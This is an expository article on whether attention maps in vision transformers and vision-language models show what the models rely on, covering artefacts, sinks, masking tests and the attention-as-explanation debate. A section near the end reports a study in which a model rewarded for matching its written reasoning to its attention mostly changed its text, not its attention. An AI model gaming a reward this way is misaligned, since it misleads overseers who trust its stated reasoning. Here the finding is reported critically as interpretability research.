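Some parts of an image receive a high weight whatever the network's task. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, the maps of individual DINOv2 heads, averaged over ImageNet photographs, mostly concentrate around the centre. Suppose two maps share a central pattern of this kind that accounts for 80% of the variation within each, and the rest, which depends on the task, is unrelated. The maps still have a correlation of 0.80.

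Correlating maps of different photographs under the same task shows how similar maps are even when the photographs differ. If these correlations already reach 0.75, a correlation of 0.80 between two tasks' maps of the same photograph is weak evidence that the tasks use the same regions. The image border can also make maps similar, as in some of Poplin and colleagues' nonspecific maps.

Artefacts in the attention maps of vision transformers cause a related problem. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced them to image patches whose feature vectors have an unusually high norm, or length. These patches appear mainly in uninformative background, such as plain sky. The network seems to reuse them as storage for its internal calculations, so a bright spot over the sky in an attention map need not mean that the sky matters for the answer.

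If one artefact patch holds 60% of the weight under two tasks, the histogram intersection of the maps is at least 0.60, even if the remaining weight falls on entirely different patches. Rank correlation is less affected, because the artefact is only one of 196 patches.

Darcet and colleagues' solution is to give the network a few extra input tokens, called registers, that don't represent any part of the image. A network trained with registers can use them for storage, and its attention maps become smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get a similar result without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens.

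Artefacts are more varied than the original study by Darcet and colleagues suggested. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that high-norm patches in the largest DINOv2 network were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in areas with little information. But they also found high-norm patches in some small networks, whereas Darcet and colleagues had associated these patches with large ones. In the second-largest DINOv2 network, a patch could dominate the attention map without having a high norm. Researchers who exclude only high-norm patches from a comparison would therefore miss some artefacts.

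Vision-language models have a similar problem with attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention without being relevant. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that irrelevant image tokens at fixed locations receive high attention from every word. The internal activations of these tokens resemble those of the marker at the start of the text, a well-known sink in language models. These sinks can make the attention maps for two different questions look alike. The division used in relative attention reduces their influence.

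### Differences that the task did not cause

Different training images can change an attention map even when the task stays the same. Trofimova and colleagues trained some networks to predict age from photographs of women's eyes and others from photographs of men's eyes, with 32,918 people in each group. Among the oldest people, the maps for women emphasised the main blood vessels more than the maps for men did. Both sets of networks predicted age, so the task can't explain this difference. However, the researchers also drew the maps on different eyes, so the training images may not be the only cause. Some of the difference may also be chance variation, since the maps varied between copies of the network trained on the same task.

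Tasks that use the same images can have very different proportions of positive labels. In Wang and colleagues' test set, 85% of the labelled photographs were positive for high HbA1c and 22% for a kidney abnormality. A network could do well on the first task by nearly always answering yes, and training would then do little to make its map focused. Many photographs also lacked a label for one or both of these tasks, so the networks may effectively have learned the two tasks from different sets of patients.

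Attention maps can also differ because the networks are not equally accurate. A network that has learned nothing about a label may produce an unfocused map. A control network trained on shuffled labels can show what a map looks like when there is nothing useful to learn. If the map for the harder task looks like the control's map, it provides little information about that task.

Selecting heads or layers after looking at the results can also create spurious differences. If each of the base vision transformer's 144 heads had a 5% chance of showing one between two tasks, about seven would do so on average, and a figure of only those heads could look striking. Choosing heads by another criterion, as Christian and colleagues did with similarity to human gaze, is safer but still limits the conclusion to those heads.

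Colour scales can exaggerate differences too, particularly when there are artefacts. If one patch has a very high weight and the brightest colour is set to the map's maximum, all the other patches look nearly black. A second map with the same pattern but no artefact would show much more detail. Drawing both maps on one fixed scale prevents the false contrast that comes from scaling them separately, and plotting the weights without the artefact shows whether the rest of the pattern changed.

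*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* trained the same architecture on the same images with four versions of the training objective. Only one version produced a very bright patch in the top left corner of the average map. This artefact was absent from the version that combined the same extra term with another. The objective may have caused the artefact, but without repeated runs, it could also be a chance result of training.

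### Designing a sound comparison

A sound comparison starts with images that have labels for both tasks, such as retinal photographs of people whose age and sex are known. The researcher trains all the networks on the same images and draws every map on the same test images. At least some images should have separate regions plausibly useful for each task, as in Yona and Greenfeld's digits with added shapes, because similar maps are otherwise hard to interpret.

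Every run should start from the same pretrained weights, with only the order of the training images and any random values in the new output layer changing between runs. Individual heads can then also be compared, because fine-tuned copies inherit the same heads, whereas the third head of one network trained from scratch has no particular connection to the third head of another. The result applies to only one pretrained network, so the experiment is worth repeating with another.

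Five runs per task are enough for the permutation test. Another five on a generic task, such as recognising everyday objects in the same photographs, would provide a baseline. If the age and sex maps differ, comparing both with the baseline helps to show which task caused the difference. For example, if only the sex maps match the baseline, that would suggest the age task caused it.

The researcher should choose the mapping method, layer, similarity measure and any cutoff before seeing the maps, then report the results for all heads. Publishing the same-task correlation for each task and the accuracy of every network also helps readers check whether one task had noisier maps or weaker predictions.

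Because the same trained vision-language model performs both tasks, researchers can repeat the comparison with several wordings of each instruction instead of several training runs, as Ling and colleagues did in their work on tissue slides. This shows whether changing the task affects attention more than rephrasing the instruction does, but only for the model tested.

Some experiments have parts of this design. He et al. compared gaze and scene type but without repeated runs, and Xia fine-tuned CLIP but without shared images.

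## What a change of attention shows about a model's reasoning

Even if a well-controlled experiment shows that a network's attention map moves when its task changes, the map may not show what the network bases its answers on. Suppose the map for age marks the blood vessels of the retina. Concluding that the network predicts age from the vessels assumes that patches with large weights add a lot to the output, that knowing the region tells us which property of the image matters, and that the answer would change if the region were different. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the map records the attention weights correctly.

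### A large weight can add very little

A patch's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the value vector that weight multiplies, but an attention map shows only the weight. Suppose a patch of sky has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5, while a patch showing a bird has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 8. The sky contributes a vector of length 0.3 and the bird one of length 0.8, so the sky contributes less than half as much as the bird even though it is six times as bright on the attention map.

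Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring contributions directly. If position i gives position j the weight αᵢⱼ, and f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the head's output projection, the contribution is

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

They applied this measure to BERT, a language model, using 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. BERT gives very large weights to the separator token, which only marks where a paragraph ends. But the larger the weight on this token, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (−0.06), but the weights were still an imperfect guide to how much each word contributed, because the vectors varied in length. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of their lengths was 22% of the mean.

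Attention weights can also understate a token's influence. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, another language model, tokens that receive little attention can have very long value vectors.

A head may put weight on an uninformative token because its weights have to sum to one, even when there is nothing useful to collect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models, explains why short value vectors are convenient in this situation. The output of a head can't be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths:

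‖Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ‖vⱼ‖

If 95% of the weight falls on a vector of length 0.1 and the rest on vectors of length 2, the output is at most 0.195 long. The layer adds this small vector to its input, which therefore passes through almost unchanged.

Some image tokens in vision-language models, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the answer. *See What You Are Told* blocked the text from receiving information from these sinks, and performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a significant drop. So if a new instruction moved attention from one sink to another, the attention map would change but the answer would probably stay the same.

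Even the length of a contribution doesn't determine how much it matters. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector can point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### A patch can carry information about other patches

An attention map can also be misleading because earlier layers mix information between patches. Suppose that after an early layer, 70% of the information in the sky patch is its own and 30% comes from the bird. If the last layer gives the sky a weight of 0.8 and the bird 0.2, the bird accounts for 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44 of the information that layer collects, more than twice its share on the map. Attention rollout only partly corrects for this, because it ignores the lengths of the value vectors.

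In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers showed models an image with a red square on the left and a blue one on the right. They then replaced the image tokens on each side with tokens from the opposite side of a second image. The models named the wrong colour when the researchers swapped the squares' tokens together with the strips of background around them. The researchers compared this with swapping the squares' tokens alone and concluded that information about left and right is spread over the background tokens. A bright patch of empty background on an attention map could therefore mark tokens that supply the position of an object elsewhere in the image.

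### The same region for different reasons

Two tasks can also depend on different properties of the same region. In a network with a single attention step, the score for task t is

score_t = w_t · Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention weight of patch i, vᵢ is its value vector, and w_t is the readout, a set of learned numbers that says how much each feature counts for the task.

Suppose a portrait has two patches, the mouth with an attention weight of 0.8 and the hair with 0.2. The first feature of each patch's value vector measures how far the corners of the lips rise, and the second measures how strongly the lips are coloured. A smiling person without lipstick might have the vector (5, 1) at the mouth and (0, 0) at the hair, which gives a weighted sum of (4, 0.8). The readout for the task "smiling" is (1, 0), which gives a score of 4. The readout for "wearing lipstick" is (0, 1), which gives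 a score of 0.8.

Now suppose the person puts on lipstick, and the vector at the mouth becomes (5, 5). The score for lipstick rises from 0.8 to 4, while the score for smiling stays at 4. The two tasks have identical attention maps before and after the change, but their scores depend on different features.

A model's attention maps can differ between tasks even when its reasoning doesn't. If all patches had the same value vector v, the weighted sum would equal v whatever the weights were. Real patches are never identical, but the more information they share, the less it matters which ones the model attends to for a given task.

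Heatmaps of facial expressions show a similar overlap. In *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of how networks recognise expressions, the maps for sadness, anger and neutral faces all highlighted mainly the forehead, the corners of the lips and the eyes. We can't learn from these maps what distinguishes a sad mouth from an angry one. The maps for disgust were more distinctive, covering the nose and the whole mouth.

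A task can even change a network's processing without selecting any region. Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design*, built such a network from VGG-16. Each task was to classify images from two ImageNet categories, such as magpies and robins. The network multiplied every feature map F in its last convolutional layer by a number g that depended only on the task:

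F′_c(p) = g_c(t) · F_c(p)

Here c is the feature, p the position and t the task. Because g doesn't depend on p, the task strengthens or weakens a feature equally across the whole image. Across many pairs of categories, the benefit of this mechanism depended less on visual clutter or object size than on the model, its training data and the task format.

A heatmap that sums this network's feature maps could still highlight different regions for different tasks. For example, if a task strengthened a feature that responds to beaks, the beak would become brighter in the heatmap. It would look as if the network had selected a location, when it had only selected a feature.

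It is uncertain how often this matters in practice, but two earlier results suggest that feature selection can matter more than location. In the tissue-slide system, swapping classifiers between tasks changed the results far more than swapping attention queries did. Removing feature selection from TOAST also reduced its accuracy more than removing position selection did.

### Changing the image to test dependence

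To find out whether an answer depends on a region, researchers can alter the region and see whether the answer changes. The simplest alteration is to cover it, but they have to choose what to put there instead. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes filling the removed area with neutral grey as the standard choice:

x̃ = M · x + (1 − M) · grey

The mask M is 1 where the image x stays visible and 0 where it is hidden. Filling the hidden region with grey removes its information completely, but a grey hole looks unlike anything in the training images. As with the inverted masks in the Atari games, a network may fail on such an input whether or not it needed the missing region. Blurring produces a less abrupt change but leaves some colour and rough shape behind. The choice of fill can also affect how well a mapping method appears to perform. The researchers optimised that paper's example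 mask with blurred filling and then scored it with grey, so they regard the scores as conservative.

Image generators can remove an object and fill in a plausible background, but they may leave traces of the edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to check whether these traces affect the model's answer. In the first, the editing software reconstructs the image with the object still in it, which shows whether editing alone changes the answer. The second compares removing objects that are relevant to the question with removing irrelevant ones. If removing irrelevant objects changed the answer just as often, the edits themselves would be a likely cause.

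An analyst could test which property of the mouth a model uses for "smiling" and for "wearing lipstick" by changing the colour of the lips but keeping their shape, then doing the reverse. If the lipstick score follows the colour and the smiling score follows the shape, the two tasks rely on different features of one region. Covering the mouth can't show this difference because it would hurt performance on both tasks.

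### Blocking attention inside a model

Researchers can also leave the image unchanged and block attention between tokens, as in the experiments with several questions about one photograph. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this by subtracting infinity from the relevant scores before the softmax, which makes those weights zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. If three patches have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first changes the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The intervention therefore removes one patch and amplifies the rest, and either change could affect the answer.

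The same paper points out that blocking a connection shows how much worse the model performs without it, not whether the model normally uses it. To test normal use, the researchers run the model on a second image and insert some of the internal vectors from that run into the run on the first image. If the answer switches to the one that fits the second image, the inserted vectors carried the relevant information.

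Blocking attention can also underestimate how much a model uses an input. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) stopped the position that produces the answer from attending to the question. Accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%, partly because tokens between the question and the answer had already copied some of the question's content. Similarly, when attention to an image region is blocked, information from that region can still reach the answer through other tokens.

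### The crossed removal test

Showing that a region matters *more* for one task than for another requires testing both tasks. A crossed test removes the region favoured by each task in turn and measures the effect on both. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the same logic to parts of a network's internal activity, under the name double dissociation. Removing each of two parts should mainly impair a different task.

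Here are two possible outcomes for a network that recognises hair colour and smiling. The numbers are invented and give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Outcome | Region hidden | Loss on hair colour | Loss on smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hair | 30 | 2 |
| A | Mouth | 1 | 25 |
| B | Hair | 6 | 12 |
| B | Mouth | 10 | 20 |

In outcome A, each task depends mainly on its own region. In outcome B, smiling is the more fragile task, and damage to any part of the photograph affects it more than it affects hair colour. This is true whether the mouth or the hair is hidden. A researcher who hid only the mouth might wrongly conclude that the region was specific to smiling.

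The regions should be similar in size, and hiding random areas of that size gives a useful baseline. The test works only when the tasks have separate regions to remove, so it could not be used for smiling and lipstick.

The closest recent image studies each ran part of this test. The retinal study by Wang and colleagues hid the vessels, macula, optic disc and background in turn and measured the effect on several tasks. Hiding the vessels affected the prediction of high HbA1c less than the prediction of kidney abnormalities. But the paper doesn't identify a region that mattered more for HbA1c, so the effect may have been smaller only because the network could barely predict HbA1c even from the full image.

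The kidney result is also fragile. The AUC before masking, 0.665, is higher than any network's kidney AUC in the paper's main results, where ResNet-50 scored 0.609. The unexplained gap between these two AUCs is as large as the effect of hiding the vessels. Each AUC also has a standard error of nearly 0.03, because there are only 655 labelled test images.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained one network on a task and another on a sensitive attribute that might serve as a shortcut. They trained a third network on the same task, using data balanced for the attribute. For each network, they ranked the cells of a grid by attribution. They then identified the regions specific to the task by looking for agreement between the two task networks that the attribute network's ranking didn't explain. An equivalent calculation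 gave the shortcut regions.

Hiding the task regions damaged classification most, across several datasets and with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. This links the maps to the networks' behaviour on the task. To complete the comparison, we would also need to know how hiding each set of regions affects the prediction of the attribute. The calculation of the task regions also includes cells that both task networks rank lower than expected, so these regions are not quite the same as bright regions.

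*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) measured two tasks but removed only the area outside the lungs, not the lungs themselves. Cropping chest X-rays to the lungs reduced how much information about race the networks encoded, while diagnostic performance stayed high. Masking everything outside the lungs also reduced the encoding of race but noticeably hurt diagnosis on X-rays from other sources. The area outside the lungs therefore seems to matter more for race than for diagnosis, although the difference between cropping and masking shows how much the result depends on how the area is removed.

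Kim and colleagues erased the retinal vessels from images and compared the effect on two tasks, but they retrained their networks, so the result doesn't show what the original networks used.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about many of these problems in models that process text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weight of each word with two other measures of its importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when they left the word out. Attention weights were often uncorrelated with the gradients. They could also frequently find very different attention weights that would give nearly the same answer. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

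Chaszczewicz reproduces one of their examples. The text states that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The model attends to the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. Moving the attention to the sentence about John hardly changes the output. But both sentences contain the same word, so the two value vectors are probably similar, and the answer would be the same either way. The example shows that more than one attention map can be compatible with an answer, but it is weaker evidence that the original map was misleading.

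In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and checked when the decision changed. Removing larger weights tended to have more effect, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effect better. Serrano and Smith described attention as a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had produced their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the trained model unchanged, so no single model had to be able to produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete model to imitate the original model's answers with different attention weights. It partly succeeded, but its weights differed less from the original ones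 than Jain and Wallace's did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether attention was needed by replacing the learned weights with equal ones. Where this did not significantly change performance, they excluded the dataset, because the attention in such a model has little to explain. In another test, they gave the weights to a simpler network as a fixed guide to which words mattered. The original weights worked better than the alternative weights, so they contained useful information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly disagree with Jain and Wallace about what counts as an explanation. They accept that attention may be one of several valid explanations, while Jain and Wallace treat the existence of very different alternative weights as a serious problem.

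Later studies criticized both sides. According to Chaszczewicz, one found little correlation among measures of importance, so disagreement between attention and gradients doesn't show which is wrong. Another argued that the original experiments covered only one type of language task and that attention explained more in others. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which only have to convince people. A doctor would find a map that marks the vessels in a retina plausible, even if it didn't reflect the model's reasoning.

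### What later work on images found

Experiments on vision transformers broadly support Serrano and Smith's moderate view. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tested several mapping methods by deleting an image's 196 patches one at a time. If a map is faithful, the score for the chosen class should fall quickly when the highest-ranked patches are deleted first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are deleted first. The paper measures faithfulness as the difference between the areas under the two score curves.

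| Method | ImageNet | VOC images with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| BiCAM, the paper's own method | 0.382 | 0.463 |

Attention rollout scored above zero, so it contained some information about what mattered, but it did much worse than BiCAM on photographs with two classes of object. A likely reason is that ordinary rollout ignores which output the analyst wants to explain. It gives one map for both objects, even if the network treats them differently.

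In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), by contrast, attention rollout on a small vision transformer gave the most faithful maps. Deleting about 40% of the image, using the pixels the map marked, reduced the transformer's performance to near chance. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was less than half that of either type of convolutional network. But a transformer that is more sensitive to missing pixels would get a better score even with a mediocre map. Comparing this result with random deletion in the same transformer would help show how much of the score is due to the map and how much to the network's sensitivity.

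Attention can be a better guide to a model's reasoning when researchers first identify which heads matter. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied cases where a picture contradicts what a vision-language model learned in training. In LLaVA-NeXT, the researchers found heads that favoured what the picture showed, and removed the patches those heads attended to most. When they removed 10% to 30% of the patches this way, the model returned to its stored knowledge much more often. Removing patches chosen by gradients had a smaller effect. Because the result comes from selected heads, it doesn't support interpreting an average over all heads in the same way.

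*CausalPrune* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Patches of an image are correlated. For instance, water tends to appear near a duck. Under the paper's assumptions, a patch's attention weight therefore combines its own effect on the answer with its association with other patches. Attention weights do have some causal effect, however, since moving weight into the relevant box improved accuracy in the experiments with open and closed questions.

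### When the written reasoning changes to fit the attention

Many newer vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the text mentions a red cup while the model attends to the cup, this agreement doesn't necessarily mean that both reveal how the model reached its answer. A training experiment from October 2026 shows another way to produce such agreement.

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a method they call Self-Saliency. For each step of written reasoning that describes the image, a separate network finds the objects mentioned and draws boxes around them. The training then rewards the model for attending to the area inside the boxes, u. With A(p) as the average attention to patch p during the step, the score is

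φ = (average of A(p) inside u) / (maximum of A(p) over the image)

The model also receives rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Only two attention heads, both in layer 22 of 36, count towards the attention score. The researchers chose them because their scores correlated best with accuracy.

A model can raise this score by moving its attention to the objects it mentions, or by mentioning things it already attends to. To tell these apart, Berger and colleagues compared the model before and after this training. When each version wrote its own text, the trained version's responses were about 35% shorter and described larger regions. The researchers then ran both versions on the same 200 pieces of reasoning, half written by each, so that differences in the text couldn't affect the comparison.

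With the text held fixed, the share of the two rewarded heads' image attention that fell inside the boxes was 0.462 both before and after training. The average share across all heads in layer 22 rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a small but statistically significant change. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model mainly adapted its text to its existing attention.

The score can also mislead because it divides by the weight of the brightest patch, so it rises if attention moves from that patch to others outside the boxes. Suppose the patches in a box average 0.01 and a patch in the corner has 0.10, which gives a score of 0.1. If half the corner's weight moves to other patches along the border, the score doubles to 0.2 although the box has gained no attention. This may have happened to some extent, since the two heads' attention moved mostly from the corners to the rest of the border.

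With Self-Saliency, the model averaged 64.3 over 25 benchmarks, slightly above the 63.5 it reached with the same training but no attention reward. Using a fixed box in the centre of every image gave 63.4, so the boxes based on the model's own reasoning seem to have helped. But better benchmark scores don't show that the text became a more accurate account of how the model reaches its answers. If a developer measures honesty by how well the text matches the attention, the measure could improve simply because the model learned to make vaguer statements about larger areas.

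### Using attention maps to check a model

Even if an attention map shows that a model uses relevant regions of an image for one task, the model may use irrelevant ones for another. Suppose a hospital has a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its maps highlight the lungs. If the hospital then uses the model to estimate how urgently a patient needs care, the model might rely on a label in the corner of the image that shows the X-ray came from a bedside scanner. The pneumonia maps can't rule this out, even if the network's weights haven't changed.

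A map that marks an irrelevant region is more useful, because it suggests a specific test. If the label is bright, the hospital can cover it, or swap labels between urgent and routine X-rays, and see whether the estimates change. It should also cover other areas of the same size for comparison. If covering the label changes nothing, the bright spot may be an attention sink. If the estimates follow the swapped labels, the hospital has found a fault that the pneumonia maps gave no reason to suspect.
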